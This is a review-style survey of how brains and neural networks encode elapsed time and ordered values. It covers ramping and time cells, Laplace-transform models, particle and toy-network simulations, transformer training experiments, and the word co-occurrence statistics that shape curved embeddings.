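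Time cells that fire later in a delay also fire for longer. *Time cell sequences during delay intervals are not dependent on brain state* (2025) confirms this in rats for delays of 10 and 30 seconds. *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed* (2022) describes the time scale as logarithmic, with many narrow fields soon after an event and fewer, wider ones later.

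### Recordings of ramping cells

Tsao, Sugar and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating time from experience in lateral entorhinal cortex*, recorded neurons in rats that ran freely for over an hour in a box whose walls were black on some trials and white on others. In the lateral entorhinal cortex, a major source of input to the hippocampus, 20.4% of 451 cells changed their firing with time alone, compared with 2.0% in hippocampal area CA3 and 4.5% in the medial entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are found. A linear decoder was 88% accurate at identifying which of 24 periods of the session the activity came from, compared with 4.2% for guessing.

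The statistical model in that study treated time as a steadily increasing number, so any cell it selected had to ramp in some way. But a separate search found little sign of time cells. Cells other than the ramping cells also carried information about time. Decoders that used only those cells did almost as well (77.2%) as decoders that used random samples of the same size (79.2%).

Monkeys have similar cells that work over seconds. Bright, Meister and colleagues (2020), in *A temporal record of the past with a spectrum of time constants*, recorded 349 entorhinal neurons while two macaques looked at images for five seconds each. Many neurons responded soon after an image appeared and then relaxed back to baseline, some within a few hundred milliseconds and others over several seconds. A decoder's estimate of the elapsed time was off by 0.93 seconds on average, a modest improvement on the 1.25-second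 average error from always guessing the midpoint.

The most detailed measurements of decay rates come from gerbils. The animals experienced a stimulus lasting 3 to 7.5 seconds and then had to run on a treadmill for the same length of time. Cao, Bright and Howard (2024), in *Ramping cells in the rodent medial prefrontal cortex encode time*, reanalysed recordings of 1,766 cells made during this task. They found 331 cells that peaked at the start of the run and then decayed, and 391 that rose towards the end. An exponential curve fitted 647 of these 722 cells better than a bell-shaped one.

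A cell's time constant is the time it takes to return 63% of the way to baseline. For the decaying cells, the middle half of the time constants ran from 0.59 to 4.00 seconds. A power law described their distribution better than one or two typical values with scatter around them. An exponent of 1 would mean the time constants are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The estimate for the rising cells was 1.05, with a 95% interval that includes 1. For the decaying cells it was 0.76, with an interval of 0.68 to 0.84, so they have a larger share of long time constants than even logarithmic spacing would give.

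Cao and colleagues take their results as strong evidence against time cells in these data. In rats, however, *Stable sequential dynamics in prefrontal cortex represents subjective estimation of time* reports that prefrontal cells fired in sequence during an interval, in an order that remained stable for weeks. When the rats misjudged the interval, the sequence had usually ended too early. The two studies used different species, tasks and recording methods, any of which could explain the disagreement.

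Recent recordings also weaken the division between ramping cells in the entorhinal cortex and sequential cells in the hippocampus. Heldman, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Time or distance encoding by hippocampal neurons via heterogeneous ramping rates*, found ramping cells in CA1, the main output area of the hippocampus. In one group, all the cells became active together when a mouse started to move, and their activity then declined at different rates. *Neural population dynamics and temporal context cells in macaque medial parietal cortex* (2026) describes cells whose activity decays at varied rates after a video starts.

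### How many decay rates bend a line into a curve

Suppose first that every cell's firing rate decays with the same time constant τ. The population's activity at time t is then a fixed list of peak rates multiplied by exp(−t/τ), so it moves along a straight line more and more slowly.

Two cells with time constants of 4 and 2 seconds trace part of a parabola. If x is the activity of the slower cell, the activity of the faster one is x², because exp(−t/2) is the square of exp(−t/4). The curve runs from (1, 1) at the event towards (0, 0). A third cell with a time constant of 4/3 seconds adds the coordinate x³, so the curve no longer lies in a plane. No exponential is a weighted sum of exponentials with other rates, so N cells with different time constants trace a curve that spans N dimensions.

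The similarity matrix nevertheless looks nothing like the striped ones in earlier sections. The inner product of the vectors for times t and u is

the sum over cells j of exp(−(t + u)/τⱼ)

This inner product depends only on the sum of the two times, so the vectors for 2 and 8 seconds have the same inner product as the vector for 5 seconds with itself. The heat map is brightest in the corner where both times are zero and fades towards the opposite corner, with no bright diagonal and no ringing.

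If the time constants are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over a wide enough range, the squared distance between the two vectors is proportional to

ln((t + u)²/4tu)

which depends only on the ratio of t to u. The vectors for 1 and 2 seconds are as far apart as those for 10 and 20. In the terms of the earlier section on screw lines, this is a screw line in the logarithm of time.

Cao and colleagues describe the same symmetry as a moving edge. If we line up the cells by time constant, the edge lies between the fast cells, which have gone quiet, and the slow cells, which are still active. As time passes, the edge moves towards the slower cells without changing shape. This is a smoothed version of the code in which each count sets one more coordinate to 1, except that cells switch off instead of on.

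### Time cells from differences between ramps

Shankar and Howard proposed in 2012 that the brain builds time cells out of decaying cells. Their starting point is the Laplace transform, which turns a function f of past time into a function of a rate s:

F(s) = ∫₀^∞ f(τ) exp(−sτ) dτ

If the past contains one brief event, t seconds ago, then F(s) = exp(−st). This is the activity of a cell whose response to the event decays at rate s = 1/τ, so a population with many decay rates holds the transform's value at many values of s. The population needs no clock to update, because each cell just loses a fixed fraction of its activity per second and adds any new input.

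Inverting the transform would recover when the event happened. An exact inverse isn't possible with finitely many cells, but an approximate one needs only differences between cells with neighbouring rates. For the earlier cells with time constants of 4 and 2 seconds, subtracting the faster cell's activity from the slower cell's gives zero at the event, when both are fully active, and zero long afterwards, when both are quiet. The difference peaks 2.8 seconds after the event. With time constants of 8 and 4 seconds, the peak comes at 5.5 seconds and is twice as wide.

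The full method takes the k-th derivative of F with respect to s. Sarkar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *"What" × "When" working memory representations using Laplace Neural Manifolds*, give the resulting activity of a cell that peaks at time τⱼ as

(t/τⱼ)ᵏ exp(−kt/τⱼ), up to a constant factor

A larger k gives narrower fields. With k = 8, a cell that peaks at 2 seconds is above half its maximum from 1.3 to 3.0 seconds, while one that peaks at 10 seconds is above half from 6.4 to 14.8. The model thus reproduces the widening of time cells, which also appears in number neurons and in the character-count features of Claude 3.5 Haiku. With logarithmic spacing, the cosine similarity of the vectors for t and u is (4tu/(t + u)²)ᵏ. The similarity matrix has a bright diagonal that widens with time, again without ringing.

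The table shows how straight each code is, measured as the direct distance between two points as a percentage of the length of the curve between them, so a straight line scores 100%.

| Population | From 1 to 10 seconds | From 1 to 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ramps with one time constant | 100% | 100% |
| Ramps with logarithmically spaced time constants | 91% | 78% |
| Time cells with k = 8 | 31% | 15% |

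A fixed linear map can turn a nearly straight curve into a strongly bent one by greatly stretching the dimensions in which the curve bends only slightly. Sarkar and colleagues found that the leading principal component of simulated ramps changes steadily with time, while that of time cells oscillates. Plots of the time cells' activity therefore appear to rotate, even though no individual cell oscillates.

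Cells whose activity rises towards a planned action are harder to explain, because exponential growth magnifies any error in the starting activity, whereas decay shrinks it. With a time constant of one second, an error grows 148-fold in five seconds. Cao and colleagues conclude that such cells can't work independently and suggest a network whose connections preserve the shape of the edge as it moves.

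### Which code is easier to read out

The time cells are a linear transformation of the ramps, so a linear readout of the ramps can produce any response that a linear readout of the time cells can. The two readouts differ in how large their weights must be and how much those weights amplify noise.

In the two-cell example, the difference peaks at a quarter of the height of either input, while independent noise in the two cells adds up to 1.4 times the noise in one. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore 5.7 times worse than for a single cell at full activity. The difference stays above half its peak over a twelvefold range of times. Combining three cells, with time constants of 6, 3 and 2 seconds and weights of 1, −2 and 1, narrows this to a sixfold range but makes the signal-to-noise ratio about 17 times worse than for a single cell.

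A readout that can only add its inputs can't isolate a moment from decaying cells, because a sum of decaying curves also decays. With time cells, a single positive connection is enough. Ramps are better for some other tasks, such as responding whenever more than five seconds have passed. A neuron can do this with one ramping input and a threshold, whereas with time cells it needs connections from every cell that fires after the five-second mark.

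*Neural Sequences as an Optimal Dynamical Regime for the Readout of Time* (Zhou, Masmanidis and Buonomano, 2020) compared the codes in mice performing a task with two intervals. The researchers recorded from the premotor cortex and the striatum. Conventional decoders recovered time equally well from both areas, although the striatum's activity was more sequential. The researchers then trained a biologically constrained artificial downstream network to read time from these recordings and from many simulated patterns of activity. The network did better with the more sequential patterns.

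The advantage thus depends on what reads the code. A decoder without such constraints can make up for an awkward code, so two codes that can be decoded equally accurately may not be equally useful to the rest of the brain. *Hippocampal sequences represent working memory and implicit timing* gives a related reason for favouring sequences: activity at different times is nearly perpendicular, which makes it easier for downstream neurons to learn arbitrary responses.

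### How many dimensions elapsed time occupies

Time cells are often thought to need many dimensions and ramping cells only a few. Cueva and colleagues (2020) measured how many dimensions monkeys' neural activity had covered by each moment of the delay in working-memory tasks. The number grew more slowly as the delay went on.

Such slow growth rules out a code that adds dimensions at a constant rate, but not time cells in general. In simulations by Sarkar and colleagues, the number of dimensions grew with the logarithm of the delay for both ramping cells and time cells. If a cell's time constant is much longer than the delay, a ramping cell has barely changed by the end of the delay, and a time cell hasn't begun to fire. Going from 1 to 10 seconds therefore adds about as many dimensions as going from 10 to 100. Because this growth reflects the spacing of the time constants, one has to look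 at the cells' tuning curves to tell which code is present.

Cao and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that a continuous range of time constants conflicts with models whose connections allow only a few dimensions. This is true in principle, but the later dimensions of a set of ramps account for little of the variance, so a low-dimensional model could still fit most of the activity.

### Ramps without a need to tell the time

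A code for elapsed time can also be a by-product of the changing content of experience, which is how Tsao and colleagues explain the entorhinal signal. They reasoned that a signal from an internal clock should be equally informative whatever the rat was doing, and tested this with a figure-of-eight track, on which every lap was much the same. Decoders identified the trial with only 10.6% accuracy on the track, compared with 21.5% in matched data from the box and 5% by chance. Time within a trial became easier to decode, with accuracy rising from near chance to 45.3%.

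Huang, Shamsnia and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic timing, not temporal prediction, underlies ramping dynamics*, went further by removing the task. They imaged neurons in the visual and parietal cortex while mice passively received repeated sights and sounds. Some neurons ramped down after a stimulus and others ramped up, at different speeds. The ramps appeared even in mice new to the stimuli, and the neurons responded almost the same way to unexpected timings whether the surrounding rhythm was regular or not. Accurate decoding of time from a population's activity is therefore weak evidence that the population evolved or learned to keep time, and the shape of its curve need not reflect what timing requires.

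### Steps that average into ramps

Some ramps may appear only when trials are averaged. Suppose a cell fires steadily after an event and then stops abruptly, with the same chance of stopping at every moment. Its average rate over many trials decays exactly as exp(−t/τ), the curve that the Laplace model predicts.

Cao and colleagues fitted their models to individual trials, but they compared only smooth shapes, so their analysis doesn't exclude steps. The variability of spike counts across trials would better distinguish ramps from steps. For example, a cell that starts at 20 spikes per second will average 5 spikes in a half-second window when its average rate has fallen by half. With Poisson noise, the variance of that count is 5 if the rate ramps down identically on every trial, but 30 if the cell has stopped completely on half the trials and still fires at its starting rate on the rest.

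Averaging over repeated trials can't explain the slowest ramps that Tsao and colleagues found, because these extend over a session that the rat experiences only once. However, their linear model could select a cell that abruptly stopped firing halfway through the session and never resumed, as well as one that ramped gradually.

Steps in single cells matter less if the cells stop firing independently. With 100 such cells, the number still firing declines fairly smoothly on every trial, and at time τ it gives the elapsed time to within about 13% of τ. A later neuron that sums their activity would receive a ramp. But if all the cells stop together, the population has only two states on any trial, and the points between them appear only in the average across trials. Averaging activation vectors for each character count could likewise create intermediate points that no single activation occupies.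 Recording many neurons at once can distinguish the two cases, because shared steps would make their spike counts rise and fall together from trial to trial.

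## Simulations and training experiments

In a simulation or a training experiment, researchers can change one possible cause of a curved code, such as the number of dimensions or the task, and see whether the shape changes.

### Points that attract and repel each other

Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in a space of three to eight dimensions, without using a network, text or PCA. The points represent successive values arranged in a loop. Each point attracts the points up to w places away on either side and repels all the others. With w = 6, which the researchers chose to match the error of their probes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, each point attracts 12 others and repels 87.

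Two points a distance r apart repel each other with strength 1/r², except at distances below 0.2, where the repulsion grows only as 5/r. At each step, the simulation adds up the forces, moves the points, applies friction and rescales every vector to length 1.

In six dimensions, the points settle into a rippled curve, and the heat map of their similarities shows two rings. The simulation never reduces any matrix to low rank, so ringing can also arise when ordered points exert forces on each other in a low-dimensional space.

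The ripples depend on how the repulsion varies with distance. If attraction and repulsion both grew in proportion to distance, like springs, the total energy would be a weighted sum of the similarities, and a plain circle would have the lowest energy however many dimensions were available. If repulsion is instead strongest at close range, keeping points from nearly colliding lowers the energy much more than moving distant points further apart, so the curve spreads into the other dimensions.

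### Changing the window and the number of dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues report that a narrower window makes the curve bend and ring more, while a wide enough window pulls it into a great circle (the largest circle that fits on the sphere). If the number of points grows while the window shrinks relative to the loop, the curve approaches one that fills the whole sphere. In the low-rank calculation, a narrower band of similarity also produced more ringing.

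Adding dimensions to the simulation also increases the bending and the ringing. In the low-rank calculation, by contrast, extra dimensions made the ringing shallower. Part of the difference is that the low-rank calculation has a target similarity of zero between distant values, while the particles continue to repel each other beyond perpendicular. Because nearly all pairs repel, little force pulls the particles toward a shared constant coordinate either.

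Curves made of equal Fourier pairs with no constant term roughly illustrate how dimension affects ringing. In four, six and eight dimensions, their lowest similarities are −0.56, −0.44 and −0.38, and their highest rebounds are 0.00, 0.02 and 0.04. As the dimension increases, the first dip gets shallower but the later rings get higher and more numerous, so whether ringing increases depends on which of these one measures.

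### The baseball seam

In three dimensions the particles form a closed curve like the seam of a baseball. Any curve longer than a great circle has to swing to either side of it. A single swing up and a single swing down merely tilt the circle, so the simplest real bend has two of each. This formula gives one such seam on a sphere of radius 1:

x = 0.75 cos θ + 0.25 cos 3θ

y = 0.75 sin θ − 0.25 sin 3θ

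z = 0.87 sin 2θ

It is 62% longer than a great circle, and its strands stay well apart.

The three-dimensional simulation easily gets stuck in poor arrangements. On the surface of an ordinary sphere, a randomly placed loop usually crosses itself, and the repulsion between strands stops it from untangling. With a fourth dimension, a slight sideways push is enough to separate two crossing strands. Gurnee and colleagues suggest either starting in four dimensions and moving to three, or widening the window until the points form a great circle and then narrowing it. The second method also usually works when the simulation gets stuck in higher dimensions.

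On the seam above, the similarity between a value and the one halfway round the loop ranges from −1 to 0.5, depending on the starting point. No rotation can slide such a curve along itself, because a rotation would keep that similarity the same everywhere. Gurnee and colleagues note that generally no linear map can slide the rippled curves in their simulation along themselves, whereas one approximately can for Haiku's curve. Crowding in the particle model can therefore account for the ripples in Haiku, but the linear shift needs another cause, such as the task of comparing counts with line widths.

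A seam in a plot of the first three principal components is weaker evidence than a seam in a space with only three dimensions, because a curve made of several Fourier pairs, which a rotation can slide along itself, may look much the same when projected onto its first three components.

### A toy network with inputs on a circle

The particle model uses forces instead of a training loss. A toy network by Chris Olah and Joshua Batson, described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), starts from data. Gurnee and colleagues credit this work with predicting the ripples, and say that Liv Gorton later observed them in the curve-detecting features of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network.

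Olah and Batson asked why networks often represent a continuous quantity with a family of separate units. For example, an image model may use about ten neurons to represent a curve's orientation, each responding to a limited range of angles, even though two neurons could represent the angle's sine and cosine.

Their network squeezes a long list of features into a few dimensions and then tries to reconstruct the list, setting negative outputs to zero. The features sit at equal steps around a circle. Each training example has a random angle θ and a random strength m, and the feature at angle φ has the value

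m cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if φ is within πℓ/2 of θ, and 0 otherwise

The length scale ℓ sets how finely the network needs to resolve the angle. With ℓ = 0.1, an example activates only the features within 9° of its angle. Two examples more than 18° apart therefore share no active features and have perpendicular input vectors, while examples at nearby angles have similar ones. The low-rank derivation assumes this pattern, but here it comes from the training data.

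If the network kept its negative outputs, minimising squared error would lead it to the same subspace as the low-rank approximation, and its code would show ringing for the same reason. When negative outputs are set to zero, negative overlaps add almost no error, which favours codes with more negative overlaps.

Olah and Batson found that the network represents the continuous circle in terms of discrete units, which they call emergent discretization. They describe the results as extremely preliminary and warn that the discretization at the smallest length scale may be a failure of training. The experiment varies the resolution the data require, but it builds in the circle and the similarity of neighbouring inputs.

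### When the count appears during training

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (ICML workshop, 2026), Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text with a fixed maximum line width. During training, the count representation formed in a fairly sudden transition (a phase change), and the model began predicting line breaks accurately at the same time.

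Chaudhari removed the subspace holding the character count at different points in training. Early on, this had no effect. As the ordered curve of counts formed and approached its final shape, removing the subspace increasingly raised the loss and suppressed the prediction of line breaks. The model therefore came to rely on the subspace as the curve formed there. The timing doesn't show whether the curve or the reliance came first, because removing the subspace can't impair line-break prediction before the model has learned it.

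The weights changed as expected for a network leaving a saddle, a point where the loss is flat but falls in some directions and rises in others. Chaudhari found low-rank changes in the attention weights and, for a time, a direction in which the loss curved downwards. Starting from smaller weights delayed the transition.

A network with two weights, a and b, shows why training takes longer when the starting weights are smaller. Suppose its output is ab, the target is 1 and the loss is (1 − ab)²/2. At a = b = 0 the slope is zero, so training can't begin there. Near that point, each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other. If both start at a small positive value α, they grow exponentially and take about ln(1/α) units of time to approach 1. Making the starting weights ten times smaller adds about 2.3 units.

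A single fixed width also removes one of the proposed reasons for a curved code. The network doesn't have to compare the count with a variable width, so it doesn't need a map that works for all widths. One could test the comparison argument by checking whether the count curve ripples less under these conditions.

### A task that favours a straight line

A different task can produce a nearly straight code. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained one-layer transformers with about 50,000 parameters to predict which of two items came first in a hidden order. The training data included only pairs of neighbours. With 15 items, this leaves 28 ordered pairs for training and 182 for testing.

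The networks learned the training pairs almost immediately. They later became accurate on distant pairs too, and the item vectors moved towards a line. At the best point in training for 15 items, position along the first principal component had a correlation of 0.96 with the hidden rank. The networks were also more confident about items further apart, as people and animals are in similar experiments. With further training, both the accuracy on distant pairs and the straightness of the line declined.

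Singh explains the line by supposing that a fixed readout direction w, of length 1, gives each item i a score sᵢ = w · hᵢ, where hᵢ is the item's vector. The network ranks two items by comparing their scores, and training requires each score to exceed the previous one by at least γ. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the shortest vectors that meet this requirement. Any part of a vector perpendicular to w adds length without changing the score, so the shortest vectors have no such part. They all lie on one line, with equal gaps of γ and the middle of the order at the origin. Runs without weight decay never formed this structure.

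In the trained network, the gaps were wider at the ends. Singh attributes this to the end items having only one neighbour each, but the shortest solution to the problem as stated has equal gaps. A more realistic loss, which keeps falling as gaps widen but by less and less, does predict the stretching. Widening a gap in the middle pushes half the items outwards, while widening the last gap moves only one. With 15 equally spaced items, widening the middle gap adds four times as much to the solution's length as widening the last one, so the end gaps grow more.

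The argument depends on using a single readout direction for every comparison. Haiku's boundary heads have to respond to a different count for each line width, which one fixed direction can't do. Singh's task doesn't require judging whether two values are equal or close, so a code that can isolate a value has no advantage in it.

The range also matters, because the vectors on a straight line get longer as items are added. The idealized argument has no limit on length, so it still gives a straight line for 150 items, but a real transformer normalises its activations. Repeating the experiment with 150 items would show whether a longer range is enough to bend the line.

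### Training Llama towards a helix

Todd and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to match a chosen shape, rather than letting the shape emerge as in the earlier experiments, and measured whether the model became better at breaking lines. They worked at layer 5, where a linear probe for the count performed best. Before this training, removing the top three principal components of the mean activations at that layer raised the average line-breaking error at width 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, so the model was already using those components to break lines.

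The target gave each count v the point

(cos(2πv/155), sin(2πv/155), v/155)

The researchers chose 155 because the model's own curve completes one turn in about that many characters, so the target turns only once over 150 counts. When the target is centred at the origin, the similarity to count 1 falls to about −0.9 near the middle of the range and returns to 0.6 at count 150. This pattern is much simpler than Haiku's, which has two faint bands on each side of the diagonal.

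Training adjusted only a small set of added weights in layers 0 to 5. One part of the loss pulled the average for each count towards its place on the helix, and another reduced the scatter of individual tokens around that average. Nothing in the loss rewarded correct line breaks. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of added weights on ordinary next-token prediction. They trained both versions on widths up to 150 characters and tested them on widths up to 300.

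| Training target | Average line-breaking error, in characters |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Correct next token | 4.6 |
| Helix | 7.3 |
| The count as a plain number | 7.9 |
| Circle only | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced straight line | 8.4 |
| The model's own averages, spread further apart | 9.0 |
| Helix in three random directions | 10.6 |

The ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variance of individual activations in the original model, 73% after ordinary training and 93% after training on the helix. Ordinary training gave the largest improvement but barely changed the fit to the helix. Most of its advantage over helix training came from prompts with few earlier lines. With five or more earlier lines, the two versions differed by about 0.4 characters.

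The helix was the best of the geometric targets, but bending contributed little. The straight line achieved 82% of the helix's improvement, and training a probe to give the plain count achieved 90%. These differences are larger than the variation between the three training runs for each target, so the bending probably does help slightly. The choice of directions mattered more, as the error was still 13.2 with the same helix in the top three principal components instead of the directions found by probes.

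Much of the improvement also lies outside the helix. When Todd and colleagues copied only the three helix coordinates from the trained model into the original, the error fell from 13.5 to 12.9. Copying the entire activation at layer 5 gave the full improvement. Over counts up to 300, the helix explained only 34% of the variance in the trained model's activations, yet the trained model beat the original at nearly every combination of line width and number of earlier lines.

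The shape had a larger effect in a second task, with questions such as which month comes four months after June. The targets were circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 for both the starting month and the number of months to add. Accuracy rose from 36% to 73%, compared with 60% for evenly spaced lines and 72% for the best version trained on correct answers. Llama uses such periodic components to add the two numbers, so the circles are closer to the computation the task requires.

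### Causes the experiments vary and causes they build in

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What they built in |
|---|---|---|
| Particles (Gurnee and colleagues) | Window width and number of dimensions | Similar neighbours, equal lengths, strong repulsion at close range |
| Inputs on a circle (Anthropic) | Resolution demanded by the data | Overlapping inputs and a narrow hidden layer |
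| Line-breaking from scratch (Chaudhari) | Size of the starting weights | One line width |
| Hidden order (Singh) | Number of items and weight decay | Questions about order only |
| Helix training (Todd and colleagues) | Target shape and directions | A model that already had a curved code |

Only the particle simulation directly varies the number of dimensions, and it has no task. The trained networks have tasks, but Singh's line and the curves in line-breaking models come from networks that differ in the number of values, the kind of comparison and the amount of other information in the activations. Training one small transformer on both kinds of task, with the same 150 values and several residual stream widths, would separate these effects. If the trade-off explains the ripples, the code should bend more when the network must pick out or match particular values than when it only has to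 order them.

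## Text statistics as the source of the curves

The training experiments in the previous section changed the task or the network, but not the statistics of natural text. Karkada and colleagues argue that those statistics are enough to produce rippled curves, even in models that learn only which words occur near each other.

### What word vectors learn

Count how often each pair of words in a large corpus occurs within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. Let P_ij be the share of these pairs made up of words i and j, and P_i the overall frequency of word i. If words occurred independently, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from independence:

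M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

An entry is 0 if two words occur together as often as expected by chance, 0.67 if twice that often, and −0.67 if half that often.

Word2vec learns one vector per word by pulling together the vectors of words that occur near each other and pushing unrelated ones apart. Karkada and others showed in 2025 that this training is approximately equivalent to choosing d-dimensional vectors whose inner products match M with the smallest squared error. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best vectors use the d leading eigenvectors of M. Coordinate m of word i is √λ_m φ_m(i), where φ_m is the m-th eigenvector and λ_m its eigenvalue. *The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec* (2020) reported numerical experiments in which word2vec's output closely tracked the leading eigenvector of a similar matrix.

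### From distance to waves

The central assumption is that M_ij depends only on the distance between the values that words i and j name. For example, January and February should occur together about as often, relative to chance, as November and December.

For values on a cycle, this part of M is circulant, so its eigenvectors are the Fourier modes derived earlier for the toy model. Years form an interval, a case that Karkada and colleagues solve for an exponential profile, exp(−|x − y|/σ), with the values placed between x = −1 and x = 1. They use the fact that a simple differential operator undoes smoothing by an exponential. Every eigenvector φ therefore satisfies the equation of a vibrating spring,

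φ″ = −k²φ (plus a constant if the average has been subtracted)

and is a sine or cosine with frequency k. Its amplitude in the word vectors is

a = √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²))

The ends of the range determine which frequencies are possible. After centring, the sines must satisfy tan k = −σk and the cosines tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²), so the waves don't complete a whole number of half-cycles across the range. The table gives the first six solutions for σ = 0.5. For the years 1700 to 2020, similarity would then fall to 37% of its peak at a separation of 80 years.

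| Component | k | Cycles across the range | Amplitude | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sine) | 2.29 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 35% |
| 2 (cosine) | 3.47 | 1.11 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 3 (sine) | 5.09 | 1.62 | 0.37 | 11% |
| 4 (cosine) | 6.48 | 2.06 | 0.29 | 7% |
| 5 (sine) | 8.10 | 2.58 | 0.24 | 5% |
| 6 (cosine) | 9.56 | 3.04 | 0.20 | 3% |

Slow waves dominate because multiplying a wave by M averages it over nearby values. A slow wave is nearly constant over a distance σ, so averaging barely changes it, while the peaks and troughs of a fast wave cancel. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the same method to categories arranged in a tree, where extra dimensions likewise add finer distinctions.

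Plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates horizontally and vertically with a fixed frequency in each direction. The two slowest components give a circle for months and an open arch for years. A third component oscillates faster, so curves that look simple in two dimensions show ripples when plotted in three.

### Why a linear probe works

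A linear readout of x has to approximate a straight line with a weighted sum of sines and cosines. On a cycle, the best readout from K Fourier pairs is the Fourier series of x cut off after K terms. The missing terms account for less than 6/(π²K) of the variance of x, so adding pairs steadily reduces the error.

x is easier to predict linearly on an interval than on a circle, because it doesn't jump from one end of its range back to the other. For the waves in the table, the first component alone predicts x with an R² of 0.92. Three components raise this to 0.98 and five to 0.994. The cosines contribute nothing, since they are symmetric about the middle of the range. We therefore can't infer what caused the waves from an accurate linear probe, like the one for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

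Karkada and colleagues tested this on word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. They fitted probes to 60 randomly chosen years and evaluated them on the rest. The error on the fitted years fell as they kept more components. The error on the other years spiked at about 60 components, when the probe had as many weights as examples, but a penalty on large weights removed the spike.

### Months, years and states

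For the main tests, Karkada and colleagues used 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They got the word vectors by computing the eigenvectors of M directly, so these tests check the assumption about text more than how training works. They also extracted activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month.

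Month co-occurrence depended mainly on the interval between the months, and an exponential profile fitted it well. The word vectors and Gemma's activations both formed the predicted circle. The word vector for May was out of place because "may" is also a verb. In Gemma, the same distortion faded over the layers when the prompt made clear that May was a month. The theory doesn't cover this effect of context.

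The curves for the years 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted waves, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that the war years have a different co-occurrence pattern from other years. In Gemma, the similarity matrix for years also had bright stripes away from the diagonal. These look much like ringing, but Karkada and colleagues attribute them to the way Gemma splits numbers into digits, which makes 1735 resemble 1835 and 1935.

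The 48 contiguous US states vary in two dimensions and are unevenly spaced, so the researchers computed the predicted waves numerically. The leading components varied slowly across the map in word vectors, a text-embedding model and Gemma. The researchers left out Gemma's first component, which mostly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

Most of these comparisons are visual, and the researchers fitted σ to the co-occurrence data. They generally couldn't predict the absolute size of the waves, because the simple theory assumes M has no negative eigenvalues, when it has about as many negative as positive ones. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* measures the fit for calendar months, using a smaller Wikipedia corpus of 17 million tokens. The distance between two months alone explained 87% of the variance in how often they occurred together.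 In the first four dimensions, the predicted and actual positions of each month had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled.

### The circle that survives deletion

The circle of months can persist without data on how often months occur together. Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry of M to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. With 1,000-dimensional vectors, the months (leaving out May) still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors came close to the deleted entries.

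The information survives in other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The researchers model this with a hidden variable t, the time of year. Word i has a preferred season t_i and occurs at time t with probability

P(i | t) = P_i (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g peaks at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently once the season is known, averaging over t gives

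P_ij = P_i P_j (1 + K(t_i − t_j))

for some function K. The dependence on distance is now a consequence of the model instead of an assumption.

It also explains why the deletion has so little effect. Suppose that 1,000 seasonal words are spread evenly over the year and that M_ij is 0.5 times the cosine of the angle between their seasons. The yearly wave then has an eigenvalue of 250. Zeroing the entries that pair the 12 months with each other changes any eigenvalue by at most 3, so the leading eigenvectors hardly change. This argument requires the vectors to have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, because otherwise they could reproduce the zeros too.

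A matrix containing only the months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, even with the month–month entries deleted. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not recover the order. Many other words carry the same information as sentences that mention two values together, so removing those sentences is a poor way to test whether text statistics shape a curve.

### Other symmetries

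A shift along the calendar is one kind of symmetry. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* extends the theory to any finite group of symmetries, and to continuous groups such as the rotations of a sphere. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. If no operation in the group changes M, the word vectors are built from the group's irreducible representations, the patterns that its operations can't break down further. For shifts around a cycle, these patterns are the Fourier modes.

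One test used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Moving every chord up by the same interval should leave the co-occurrence statistics unchanged, and so should a mirror operation that swaps major and minor. These symmetries explained 82% of the variance in the chord matrix. In the leading plane, the chords formed the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory, and the average cosine similarity with the predicted positions was 0.98.

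Stars provide a closer analogue of ripples. Earlier work by other researchers found that language models place stars and constellations on a sphere. The theory predicts additional waves over the sphere, called spherical harmonics, just as it predicts faster waves alongside the circle of months. These appeared in the expected order in five of the seven models examined. The same structure was weaker in 131,000 tokens from four star guides, which the researchers had selected from 24 astronomy books because their word statistics reflected positions in the sky. Word statistics in a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia had almost no relationship to those positions, so the kind of text matters more than the amount.

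Words that differ in discrete attributes, such as singular versus plural, form parallelograms rather than curves. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) explains this pattern using the co-occurrence matrix.

### Correlated features in superposition

Text statistics also change how interference works in superposition. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that overlap between features can help a network when the features tend to occur together, whereas the usual account treats overlap as noise to suppress. They trained a network to compress and then reconstruct a list of which of 10,000 words appear in a passage. In this network, the vector for "December" overlaps with the vector for "Christmas", so when both words are present, the overlap strengthens the reconstruction of "Christmas". If all twelve months are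 present, their contributions to that reconstruction nearly cancel.

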